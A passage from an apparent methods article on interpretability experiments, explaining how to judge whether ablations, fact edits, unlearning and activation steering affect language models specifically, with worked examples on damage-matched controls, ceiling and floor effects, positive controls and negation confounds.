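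A control matched on damage can show whether an ablation affects the target task specifically or harms the model in general. The researcher chooses a general measure of damage, such as perplexity on ordinary text, and removes random parameters until that measure worsens as much as it did under the targeted ablation. The researcher then compares scores on the target task. In a hypothetical example, a targeted ablation raises perplexity from 10 to 18 and lowers a coding score from 60% to 5%. Removing the same number of random parameters raises perplexity only to 10.2 and lowers the score to 58%, so the targeted ablation looks highly specific. The researcher then removes more random parameters until perplexity also reaches 18. A coding score of 8% at that point would mean that general damage explains nearly all of the targeted ablation's effect, while a score of 45% would mean that most of the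 effect is specific to coding.

Matching is most important when the targeted ablation does a lot of general damage. *SCALPEL* (2026) uses 24 tasks to test a method that edits a model's weights to remove one capability at a time. Removing translation lowered the translation score by 25 points, while perplexity stayed at about 11 and the average score on other capabilities rose slightly, so this result hardly needs a damage-matched control. Removing language generation lowered its score by a similar 22 points but raised perplexity from 11 to 51, so a control is needed there. Perplexity is a poor measure for the match, however, because predicting text is a large part of generating it. A researcher would have to match the damage on something else, such as accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

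## Side effects of steering, editing and unlearning

Some interventions are meant for practical use. Editing changes a stored fact, unlearning removes a topic, and steering pushes the model's activations towards a behaviour such as honesty. An off-target effect in these cases complicates interpretation and is also a fault that users may notice. The altered model usually writes free text, which researchers often score with a second language model, called the judge. Control tasks are typically questions about neighbouring facts, general benchmarks and measures of fluency.

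### Editing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an editing method, ROME, and a dataset for testing its side effects, CounterFact. ROME treats one weight matrix W in an MLP block as a lookup table. When the model reads a name such as "Danielle Darrieux", a French actress, the block's neurons produce a vector k₀, the key, and W turns it into an output that carries facts about her. To make the model answer that her mother tongue is English, ROME finds an output v₀ that leads to that answer and changes W so that k₀ produces it. For any other key k, the output then changes by

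(v₀ − W k₀) · (k₀ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k₀ᵀ C⁻¹ k₀)

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The fraction is 1 for Darrieux's own key and close to zero for keys unlike hers, so the edit should have little effect on facts about other people.

CounterFact contains 21,919 false statements to insert in this way. Its neighbourhood score measures side effects on similar subjects. The score is the share of prompts about those subjects for which the edited model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. After the Darrieux edit, for example, the model should still give French a higher probability than English as Montesquieu's native language.

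An older test, which used an unrelated fact drawn at random, showed little damage from editing. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on it before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with any of seven methods, with ordinary fine-tuning scoring lowest. On CounterFact, where the edits were also harder, fine-tuning lowered the neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%, while ROME lowered it only to 75.4%.

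*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) showed that this score also missed a serious side effect. After ROME was used to move the Louvre to Rome in a small GPT-2 model, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the prompt first mentioned the Louvre. The formula suggests that this happens because the key for "Louvre" triggers the full change whenever the name appears, whatever the question, and later words can pick up the altered output through attention. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts do not mention the edited subject, so they rarely trigger the change.

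Their version, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. For example, the model reads that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then has to give Montesquieu's native language. The table shows neighbourhood scores, in per cent, for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers.

| Editing method | Original prompts | With the edited statement first |
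|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited model also loses 20 points, probably because the added sentence primes it to answer "English", so the edited models should be compared with it on the same prompts. ROME scores 4 points below the unedited model on the original prompts and 30 points below on the new ones. For MEMIT, the gap grows from 1 point to 23, and for constrained fine-tuning from 4 to 9. Fine-tuning may do less damage partly because it changes the model's answers less reliably. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, its edits carried over to 48% of paraphrases, compared with 99% for ROME.

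The neighbourhood score also compares only two words, the old answer and the new one. After the Louvre edit, the model gave more weight to related words such as "Vatican" too. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added a measure that covers the whole vocabulary, the KL divergence:

KL = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / P′(w)]

P(w) is the probability that w is the next word before the edit, and P′(w) is the probability after it. Priming alone does not raise this measure, because the original and edited models receive the same prompt. Adding the edited statement to the prompt increased the measure about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning.

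Later papers adopted the harder prompts, including *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023). *Relation Also Knows* (2024) adds a second specificity score, which measures whether an edit distorts unrelated facts about the same subject. ROME is especially likely to distort these facts because its key depends on the subject's name and hardly at all on which fact about the subject is requested.

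### Erasing a topic

Unlearning aims to remove everything a model knows about a topic, so the neighbouring concepts to test are other topics. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tested unlearning on 18 topics, including Harry Potter and the Second World War. Their method, EMBER, edits the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. It looks for components shared by a few related tokens, such as "Hogwarts" and "wand", and subtracts those that belong to the unwanted topic. They ran EMBER alone and together with methods that alter the MLP blocks.

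The control questions covered neighbouring topics, such as other fantasy novels. Each question had a multiple-choice version and an open-ended version. Suslik and colleagues tested general knowledge separately with MMLU. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Gemma 2 2B. CRISP is an earlier method that fine-tunes the model to suppress sparse autoencoder features linked to the topic.

| Method | Erased topic, multiple choice | Erased topic, open-ended | Neighbours, multiple choice | Neighbours, open-ended | MMLU |
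|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 52.3 | 89.2 | 81.9 | 54.2 |
| EMBER | 49.4 | 25.3 | 86.4 | 77.1 | 53.7 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 2.1 | 70.9 | 41.9 | 52.6 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2 | 10.1 | 82.0 | 69.1 | 53.2 |

CRISP lowered the model's score by 40 points on open-ended questions about neighbouring topics but by only 1.6 points on MMLU. If MMLU had been the only control task, CRISP would have looked almost perfectly specific.

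MMLU stays nearly flat mainly because it averages over 57 subjects, few of which are closely related to fantasy novels. If 2% of the questions concerned neighbouring topics and accuracy on them fell by 40 points, the total score would fall by only 0.8 points. The randomly drawn facts in the older editing test had the same weakness. Answer format also matters, since a model may recognise an answer that it can no longer produce. But accuracy on neighbouring topics fell by 18 points even with multiple choice, which is also MMLU's format, so most of the remaining difference probably comes from the topics MMLU covers.

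Adding EMBER to CRISP restored 27 points on the open-ended neighbour questions, but also 8 points on open-ended questions about the erased topic, so part of the gain may come from weaker erasure. In the multiple-choice version, which Suslik and colleagues used to tune the methods, the combination did better on both the target and the control questions. They suggest that methods which ignore the embeddings compensate with more aggressive changes elsewhere, which damage other knowledge.

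A control added random noise to the same token embeddings that EMBER edits, scaled to the size of EMBER's edits. In Llama 3.1 8B, EMBER lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the erased topics from 84.4% to 45.8%, while the noise lowered it only to 76.9%. Randomly perturbing those embeddings was therefore not enough to erase the topics.

Other prompts used the edited words in unrelated contexts. A Gemma model that no longer recognised Harry Potter could still describe Prince Harry. After a similar edit to remove Valentine's Day, Llama could describe the scent of a rose, but got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film. Across the 18 topics, incoherent answers were more common for words closely tied to the erased topic, including with methods that leave the embeddings unchanged.

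### An effect matrix for steering

Steering adds a vector to the activations at one layer while the model reads and writes:

h′ = h + α n v

Here v is a direction of length 1, n is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α sets the strength. Researchers usually find v by subtracting the average activation for prompts that suppress a behaviour from the average for prompts that encourage it.

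Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built a large effect matrix for steering. They defined 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, giving examples and keeping answers minimal, and tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 47 to 52 of the 67, depending on the model, and only these became rows of the matrix. This excludes directions that seem free of side effects because they do very little.

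For each row, the model answered 96 prompts at five strengths, four times each. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Ong and colleagues fitted a line to the scores for each prompt and averaged the slopes. They then multiplied the average by the range of strengths to get the total change in score, which is the matrix entry.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The experiment typically couldn't detect effects smaller than 0.10 to 0.12 points, so some of the remaining pairs may have effects below that size.

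Steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. This suggests that the side effects do not come from disturbing the activations in general, but the control covered only six cells of the matrix and one random seed. Random directions are also a weak control, as they are for small erasures. The other rows of the matrix are a stricter control because they show the effects of steering towards a different real behaviour.

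Many of the side effects follow one pattern, which accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Some directions make the model elaborate, adding examples, explanations and suggestions, while others make it terse. For example, steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points in the smallest model. Ong and colleagues checked whether the pattern arose because the judge gave longer answers higher scores on many behaviours. Differences in length explained at most 19% of the variance, and the pattern remained after they corrected the scores for length. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern in the same judge's scores explained only about 10% of the variance.

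A second AI judge agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93. One of the researchers also rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours, but the correlation between these ratings and the judge's scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and reached the planned minimum of 0.70 for only four behaviours. For the rest, the judge may partly be scoring something other than what the behaviour's name suggests.

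### Predicting side effects from similar directions

Measuring a whole matrix takes about 128,000 answers per model, so predicting side effects in advance would be useful. A common shortcut is to compare two steering directions by cosine similarity, assuming that similar directions have similar effects. In Ong and colleagues' data, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance for behaviours left out of the fit, and only 1% in one model. The best variant of the measure explained 23%.

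One reason is that side effects, unlike similarity, are not symmetric. Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. A single similarity score cannot predict both effects. Similarity to the direction for refusing requests, which some researchers use as a safety check, also failed to predict how much steering changed refusal.

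Their alternative is to estimate how a steering vector changes by the time it reaches a later layer, and then read the result with a probe for each behaviour:

predicted effect of i on j = (T vᵢ) · rⱼ

T is a linear map from the steered layer to the later one, and rⱼ is the probe for behaviour j. Both come from unsteered text. For newly steered behaviours, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The sign was right for 68 to 78% of the strongest predictions, compared with 66 to 75% for cosine similarity's own strongest predictions, a difference that was not statistically significant. These predictions could help researchers choose control tasks, but they are too inaccurate to replace the tests.

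### When honesty costs exam points

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used steering to restore honesty in models instructed to hide a mistake. They compared three methods. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token. The other two act only on tokens whose position ρ along the honesty direction falls below a boundary m, which a classifier learned from honest and dishonest answers. The target method moves these tokens to a fixed point far on the honest side. The mirror method moves each one by 2α(m − ρ), so tokens just below the boundary hardly move.

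The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B at the strengths they selected. The judge scored the model's honesty and coherence under the dishonest instructions from 0 to 100. MMLU scores are accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 82.2 |
| Uniform | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9 |

The target method lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, although it was designed to leave harmless text alone. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest answers, and exam questions are neither. Many neutral tokens fell below the honesty boundary, so the method steered them too. For example, if the boundary is at 0 and the target is at 5, the method moves a neutral token at −0.1 by 5.1, almost as far as the 6 it moves a clearly dishonest token at −1. The mirror method with α = 4 moves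 the neutral token by 0.8 and the dishonest one by 8. The target method did not reduce general ability in Qwen3.6-27B, the other model tested.

The mirror method caused a loss of only 3 points, but it restored less honesty. It was already at the highest strength that Herbster and colleagues tried, so it is unclear how many points it would lose if it matched the target method's score of 77. A fair comparison of specificity would require measuring both methods' side effects at the same level of honesty.

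General damage to a model can also make the on-target effect look larger than it is. In the social game Among Us, impostors win by lying to the other players. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute the increase to honesty rather than worse play because, they say, neither method measurably reduces capability. The MMLU result contradicts that capability claim for the target method, so the mirror method's smaller effect is better evidence that honesty caused the increase.

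Uniform steering also made replies more repetitive as conversations went on. When Herbster and colleagues used it to make the model more compassionate, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% over ten turns. The share stayed stable with the mirror method.

### Comparing models of different sizes

Comparing interventions across models also requires deciding what counts as the same intervention. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) examined this with directions for concepts such as Paris or Einstein. Steering seemed to work better as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters under a simple method that used the same raw strength and relative layer for every model and scored only the probability of the target word's first token.

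A fixed raw strength changes activations by different proportions in different models, because both the activations and the concept directions vary in length. In these models, the added vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the activation it changed. Wu and colleagues instead set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. They chose the layer and strength using one set of concepts, then tested those choices on another.

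They also replaced the score with a test of specificity. The Paris direction had to raise the probability of words about Paris relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither. With all these changes, steering worked at every size. The effect grew by 0.31 for each doubling in size, but this trend was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73).

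Wu and colleagues conclude that the original trend depended on all three choices together, and that correcting any one of them removes it. Their evidence is incomplete because they used the new score in all four combinations of raw or adjusted strength with a fixed or selected layer and strength. They showed that the trend is no longer significant once the score changes, but did not test whether either of the other corrections would be enough alone. With only the score changed, the interval was −0.02 to +0.62, which barely includes zero. The data therefore don't settle whether steerability grows with size, though the simple method clearly could not have shown that it does.

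The same audit tested for a double dissociation between languages in 17 models. Removing neurons important for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in all 17, but removing neurons important for English harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When Wu and colleagues instead selected neurons by how strongly they responded to each language, each of these effects was significant in seven of nine models. So whether English looked separable depended largely on how they chose the neurons.

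### What broad tests gain and lose

A small battery of minimal pairs covers only the side effects its designer thought of. Ong and colleagues tested more than 3,000 pairs of behaviours in each model and found effects that few people would have predicted, such as the opposite effects of thoroughness and uncertainty. Free text also reveals faults that a choice between two words would miss, including repetition, loops and the spread of an edited fact through a conversation.

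The drawback is that a change in score no longer has one obvious cause. If steering towards minimal answers leads to fewer examples, the steering may have affected the model's use of examples directly, or the shorter answers may have had no room for them. A fall in MMLU could come from lost knowledge, trouble with the answer format or a general disturbance. Herbster and colleagues found their explanation by checking where neutral tokens lay along the honesty direction, which they could not have learned from the exam scores.

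Careful pairing can recover some of this clarity in a realistic test. CounterFact+, for example, separates the effect of the added sentence from that of the edit. Researchers could test steering similarly, perhaps by asking for exactly three sentences with and without steering and checking whether the examples still disappear.

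## Ceilings, floors and tasks of unequal difficulty

When one task in a pair is much harder than the other, the same damage lowers their scores by different amounts, even if the tasks are otherwise carefully matched. Researchers may then mistake general damage for a specific effect, or miss a real one.

### Equal damage, unequal drops

A model gets an item right if the margin, its preference for the right answer over the wrong one, is above zero. Suppose the margins within each task are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an intervention lowers every margin by 0.5. The table shows the effect on three tasks of different difficulty. The last column gives the shift that would lower accuracy by 10 points.

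| Average margin before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in points | Shift that costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 99.4% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 1.25 |
| 1.79 | 96.3% | 90.1% | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 50.0% | 19.1 | 0.27 |

The damage is the same in every row, but the hardest task loses over 11 times as many points as the easiest. This happens because only items with a margin between 0 and 0.5 change from right to wrong. That range contains 19% of the items on the hardest task, where it lies next to the peak of the bell curve, and 1.7% on the easiest, where it lies far out in the tail.

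An easy control task can therefore make a blunt intervention look specific. As before, an intervention passes if the score falls by at least 10 points on the target task and by no more than 2 on the control task. If the average margin is 0.5 on the target task and 2.5 on the control task, the intervention in the table passes both tests, even though it harmed the two tasks equally.

An easy target task can make a real effect look absent. If the tasks swap roles and the intervention lowers only the target margins by 0.5, the target score falls by 1.7 points, which looks like no effect. Even an intervention that lowers the target margins by 1 and the control margins by 0.1 fails both tests, because the target score falls too little (6.1 points) and the control score falls too much (3.6 points).

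If accuracy starts near the ceiling and doesn't drop after an intervention, that is evidence against a large effect but not against a moderate one. In one of Billa's failed checks, BERT has a baseline of 96.3%, which would fall a long way if the model lost everything it uses to fill in "not" or "never". But the shift of 0.5 lowers accuracy by only about 6 points, or three extra errors in a test of 50 items, which a researcher could easily miss. Researchers often describe a ceiling as if the score couldn't fall at all, and Billa explains the failed check by saying the high baseline was "leaving no room to detect a drop after erasure".

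A floor is a more serious problem than a ceiling, because a model that is already guessing has no information left to lose.

### An older problem in psychology

Psychologists faced the same problem decades ago when they compared groups of people. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Chapman and Chapman (1984) look back on their 1973 book about disordered thought in schizophrenia. People with schizophrenia tend to do worse than others on almost every kind of task, so researchers searched for tasks on which they did especially badly. The findings conflicted, and Chapman and Chapman began to suspect that many reflected only the general impairment.

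Their explanation was that tasks differ in discriminating power, which is how well they separate strong performers from weak ones. A group with a general impairment falls furthest behind on the tasks with the greatest reliability and variance, which tend to be those with items of medium difficulty. They write that a surprisingly large number of findings turned out to be artefacts of this kind. They extend the warning to studies of brain damage and to many others in which accuracy varies between conditions. A comparison of an intact model with an altered one would be such a study.

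*Evidence of Systematic Attenuation in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficits in Schizophrenia* illustrates the opposite error with a test of working memory. According to the study, tasks that are too hard or too easy measure ability imprecisely and so shrink the differences between groups.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that this problem can also arise without extreme scores. He imagined a memory experiment in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall falls further in one condition, but this does not establish that forgetting is faster there, because the probability of recall is only an indirect measure of how much information remains in memory. Depending on the curve that relates the two, that condition could lose more information than the other, the same amount, or less.

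A specificity claim has the same form as the claim about forgetting. It states that an intervention's effect depends on the task, which statisticians call an interaction. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an everyday example of an interaction that depends on the scale of measurement. On a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Wagenmakers and colleagues treat ceilings and floors as one symptom of this dependence on scale, which also arises with response times that are nowhere near a limit.

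Changing the scale can even change which task seems more affected. Suppose that an intervention adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the margins instead of lowering them. Accuracy falls by about 3 points on the easiest task in the table and by 5 on the hardest, so the hardest seems more affected. But the average margin divided by the spread of the margins, another common measure, falls from 2.5 to 1.77 on the easiest task and only from 0.5 to 0.35 on the hardest, which makes the easiest seem more affected.

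Loftus concludes that if we know only that better memory gives better recall, only crossover interactions are safe to interpret. In a crossover, the order of the scores changes, and stretching or squeezing their shared scale cannot undo that change. For example, an ablation might lower the target score from above the control score to below it.

A double dissociation is especially useful when tasks differ in difficulty because it compares the effects of the two ablations within each task, so the tasks don't need a common scale. Scores on both tasks must still be far enough from the ceiling or floor to show which ablation has the larger effect.

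### Copying and arithmetic in GPT-2

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found a ceiling and a floor in the same experiment. In the target task, copying, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters, 144 attention heads) read four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. The control task was adding two numbers between 1 and 20. The model got 99.5% of the copying items right and 0.0% of the sums. With accuracy as the measure, any heads whose removal harmed copying would have looked perfectly specific, because the arithmetic score could not fall.

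Huang therefore measured the log probability of the right answer. The average natural log probability was −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for arithmetic, or typical probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%. So the model almost always copied the right word but wasn't very confident in it, and its confidence could still fall a lot.

To find the heads that matter for copying, Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 copying examples and chose the five whose removal most lowered the log probability of the right word. On 100 new examples, removing one of these five heads lowered it by 0.41 on average, which cuts the word's probability by about a third. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an average effect, nor did any of 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads.

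To test whether the heads matter only for copying, Huang subtracted the drop in arithmetic performance from the drop in copying performance and compared the result with the same difference for random heads. Huang repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads. The table gives the results for GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying accuracy | 99.5% | 90.0% |
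| Arithmetic accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fall in log probability on copying, chosen heads | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| The same, random heads | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Fall on copying minus fall on arithmetic, chosen heads | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| The same, random heads | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| p-value for this difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In GPT-2 small, removing the chosen heads lowered the log probability on arithmetic by about 0.27, two-thirds of the fall on copying, which leaves a difference of 0.14 between the two tasks. Nearly 8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large. Huang then ran a larger test with 500 examples per task, and committed in advance to reporting the result. The chosen heads again had a larger effect on copying than any random set, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. Huang concludes that the evidence for specificity in GPT-2 small is not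 robust.

In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the difference was larger than for any of the 1,000 random sets. The same procedure found heads that seem specific to copying in one model but not the other. Huang ran the larger test only on GPT-2 small, where the estimate fell by more than half, so the DistilGPT2 result needs a similar check.

Arithmetic is a weak control task in both models, even when measured by log probability. If a model can't add, an ablation can neither spare nor damage its ability to add. The score still changes, but the change may reflect something else, such as how readily the model writes a number after an equals sign.

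The comparison also depends on the scale, as Loftus would predict. For a typical copying item with a starting probability of 44%, a fall of 0.41 in log probability equals a fall of about 0.64 in log odds. For arithmetic, where the probabilities are tiny, the two scales give almost the same number. The difference between the tasks would therefore be about 0.37 in log odds, compared with 0.14 in log probability. This rough calculation still doesn't support the specificity claim, because the results for random heads would change too.

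Huang's project began with a fault in an existing program Huang was auditing, and no choice of tasks or scores could have corrected it. Each attention head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The model joins the outputs of the 12 heads in a layer into a vector of 768 numbers, then multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. Removing a head means setting its 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. The program set 64 numbers to zero after the multiplication, when each already combined contributions from all 12 heads.

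The program ran normally and produced a plausible ranking of heads, but its estimates of their importance had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and its top five heads were entirely different. On DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five again had no heads in common. Huang's corrected code includes tests to confirm that an ablation changes only the chosen head's numbers before the mixing step, and that switching the ablation off restores the original output. These tests take little effort, and researchers should run them before any battery.

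### Continuous scores

A continuous score, such as the margin or the log probability, reveals changes that accuracy misses because they are too small to alter an answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends such scores especially when searching for the components behind a behaviour. Many components usually contribute to an answer, but accuracy may register only the one that happens to tip it from wrong to right, making the others seem unimportant.

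They most trust the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting all the scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log probabilities. An effect on this difference depends less on the starting point than an effect on probability does. In their example, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

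Each continuous metric can mislead in its own way. The log probability of the right answer hardly rises once the model is nearly certain. It also can't distinguish a component that favours the right name from one that favours names in general. The logit difference can, but it may make general damage look like a specific effect. An intervention that makes the model's predictions more uniform shrinks the difference on items the model got right and makes it less negative on items the model got wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the scores of the two answers separately.

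A continuous score can also change when only the model's confidence has changed. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last layer that increase the overall size of the activation vector but hardly favour any token directly. The model then rescales the vector to a standard size, which shrinks all the logits together. The predictions become less confident, but their order stays almost the same. On repetitive text, limiting one such neuron in GPT-2 small to its average activity reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, by up to 70%.

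Such a neuron slightly lowers the log probability of the correct answer when the model is right, and keeps it from falling very low when the model is confidently wrong. Removing the neuron should therefore raise the log probability on an easy task and lower it on a hard one, even if the model's answers stay the same. If the target task is hard and the control task is easy, a researcher could mistake this difference for a specific effect. Averaging over right and wrong answers may instead hide the change. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ablating three confidence neurons lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the model's average prediction error by only 0.1%.

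Margins also bias the comparison between tasks, but in the opposite direction from accuracy in the earlier table. If an intervention multiplies every logit by 0.8, a margin of 2.5 falls by 0.5 while a margin of 0.5 falls by only 0.1, so the intervention appears to affect the easy task more. Reporting accuracy as well as the margin would show that no answers had changed.

### Harder, matched and rescaled tasks

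Another way to avoid a ceiling is to use harder items. For a task with two possible answers, an intact accuracy of around 85% is a reasonable compromise. Under the same assumptions as before, lowering the margins by 0.5 would reduce accuracy by about 15 points, leaving it about 20 points above chance. But harder items may be hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. If a researcher makes a negation task harder by using rare words, an intervention that disrupts only the processing of rare words will lower the score.

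Matching the tasks' difficulty prevents the most obvious errors. Loftus's argument supports doing this, because if two tasks start with equal scores and end with unequal ones, no change to a shared scale can remove the difference. But equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal sensitivity. Suppose two tasks both start at 80% accuracy, and the margins have a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 3 on the second. Lowering every margin by 0.5 reduces accuracy to 63% on the first task but only to 75% on the second.

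For this reason, Chapman and Chapman recommend matching tasks on reliability as well as difficulty. With a language model, a researcher can go further and select items so that the two tasks have similar distributions of margins. The selected items may not represent the original tasks, however. If nearly all the control items are easy, the few that match the target items are likely to be unusual.

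Rescaling the scores allows for differences in chance level and in the intact model's accuracy. The usual formula gives the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

retained = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

Suppose that accuracy falls from 85% to 70% on a four-choice task and from 90% to 80% on a two-choice task. The raw falls are 15 and 10 points, but each task has lost a quarter of its above-chance accuracy. Comparing these proportional losses is fair if the intervention makes the model guess on some items it could previously answer. Under that assumption, the model could answer 80% of the items in each task without guessing before the intervention and 60% after.

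If the intervention weakens every item a little, however, rescaling makes the distortion worse. If we treat the tasks in the earlier table as two-choice tasks, the easiest loses 3% of its above-chance accuracy and the hardest loses 100%. The ratio between these losses is about 30, compared with 11.6 for the raw falls. The formula is also unstable when the intact model is close to chance. For example, it gives a loss of 148% of above-chance accuracy on Billa's negation inference task.

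### Positive controls

None of these adjustments proves that a task's score would have dropped if the intervention had caused damage. A positive control tests this by applying an intervention that should lower the score. If the score doesn't change, the check is inconclusive.

Medical researchers face the same question when a trial finds no difference between two treatments, since both may have worked or neither may have. Guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one. A trial that finds a difference has demonstrated this sensitivity, but one that finds no difference generally needs other evidence of it. Likewise, a fall in one of a battery's control scores shows that the task can register damage, but an unchanged score could mean either that the intervention did no damage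 or that the task couldn't detect it.

An effect matrix with several concepts already contains positive controls. In the first invented matrix, removing grammatical number greatly lowers the agreement score. This shows that the score is sensitive to damage, so its tiny fall after removing negation is informative. For a control task with no matching concept, such as a general knowledge test, a researcher could add increasing amounts of noise to the activations and find the smallest amount that reliably lowers the score.

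The target task also needs a positive control, particularly if removing the concept has no effect. Rozanova and colleagues in effect ran one when they erased information about the correct answer, and four of their five models showed no large drop in performance.

Researchers can settle these checks before they see any results. Under BMC Biology's *Registered Reports* format, reviewers assess a study's methods before the authors collect the data, and authors must describe any quality checks that don't depend on the hypothesis, such as positive controls and the absence of floor or ceiling effects. For a battery, researchers could set a range for the intact model's accuracy and a minimum drop in accuracy under the positive control, then replace any task that misses either requirement.

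A positive control that does severe damage shows that the score can move, but not that it would reveal a moderate side effect. For example, lowering every margin by 2.5 would bring the easiest task in the table from 99.4% to 50%, but lowering every margin by 0.5 would reduce its score by only 1.7 percentage points. A positive control should therefore be about as mild as the smallest side effect that the researcher wants to rule out.

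## Confounds inside the tasks: similarity, answer format and shortcuts

Even when tasks are equally difficult, results can be misleading because the effect of removing a concept depends partly on how the researcher built the task. Shared words or the symbols that stand for the answers may affect the score, and a model may solve a task without using the concept. Removing the concept can even raise the score on a task that seems to need it.

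### How removing negation can help

In some tasks, the model turns each sentence into a vector and gets an item right if the premise has a higher cosine similarity with the right answer than with the wrong one. Suppose the premise is "The shop is not open", the right answer is "The shop is closed" and the wrong answer is "The street is not wide". The shared "not" makes the premise and the wrong answer look alike, whatever the two sentences mean.

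A small example shows how this can decide the ranking. It has three axes at right angles, e₁ and e₂ for content and n for negation:

premise = e₁ + n

right answer = 0.8 e₁ + 0.6 e₂

wrong answer = 0.2 e₁ + 0.98 e₂ + n

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The right answer has length 1, and the other two vectors have length 1.41.

| | Premise and right answer | Premise and wrong answer | Ranking |
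|---|---|---|---|
| With negation | 0.8 / 1.41 = 0.57 | 1.2 / 2 = 0.60 | wrong |
| Negation removed | 0.80 | 0.20 | right |

On other items, removing negation makes the model switch from the right answer to the wrong one. If the right answer is "The shop is not letting customers in" (0.6 e₁ + 0.8 e₂ + n) and the wrong one is "The shop is open late" (0.8 e₁ + 0.6 e₂), the similarities are 0.80 and 0.57, so the model is right. Removing negation changes them to 0.60 and 0.80, so the model is wrong. On a test with 60 items of the first kind and 40 of the second, removing negation would raise accuracy from 40% to 60%. With the proportions reversed, it would lower accuracy from 60% to 40%. The model and the erasure are the same in both tests, so the direction of the effect depends only on the choice of items.

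The balance between such gains and losses can also differ between layers, because the negation axis is stronger in some layers than in others. Suppose removing negation changes accuracy by −12, −4, +6 and +10 points at four layers. The average change is zero, although the removal affected the score at every layer. Billa gives this kind of explanation for the negation inference task whose score fell at layer 6 but rose on average over the deeper layers.

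*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) offers evidence that a shared negation axis exists, at least in models that match images with text. Adding "not" to the name of a concept moved its vector by 31% of the vector's length. The movements for different concepts were in broadly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. A component of that size would change which answer scores higher only when the scores are already close. If n had 31% of the length it has in the example, a wrong answer would outscore the right one only if its content similarity with the premise was above 0.74, compared with 0.8 for the right answer.

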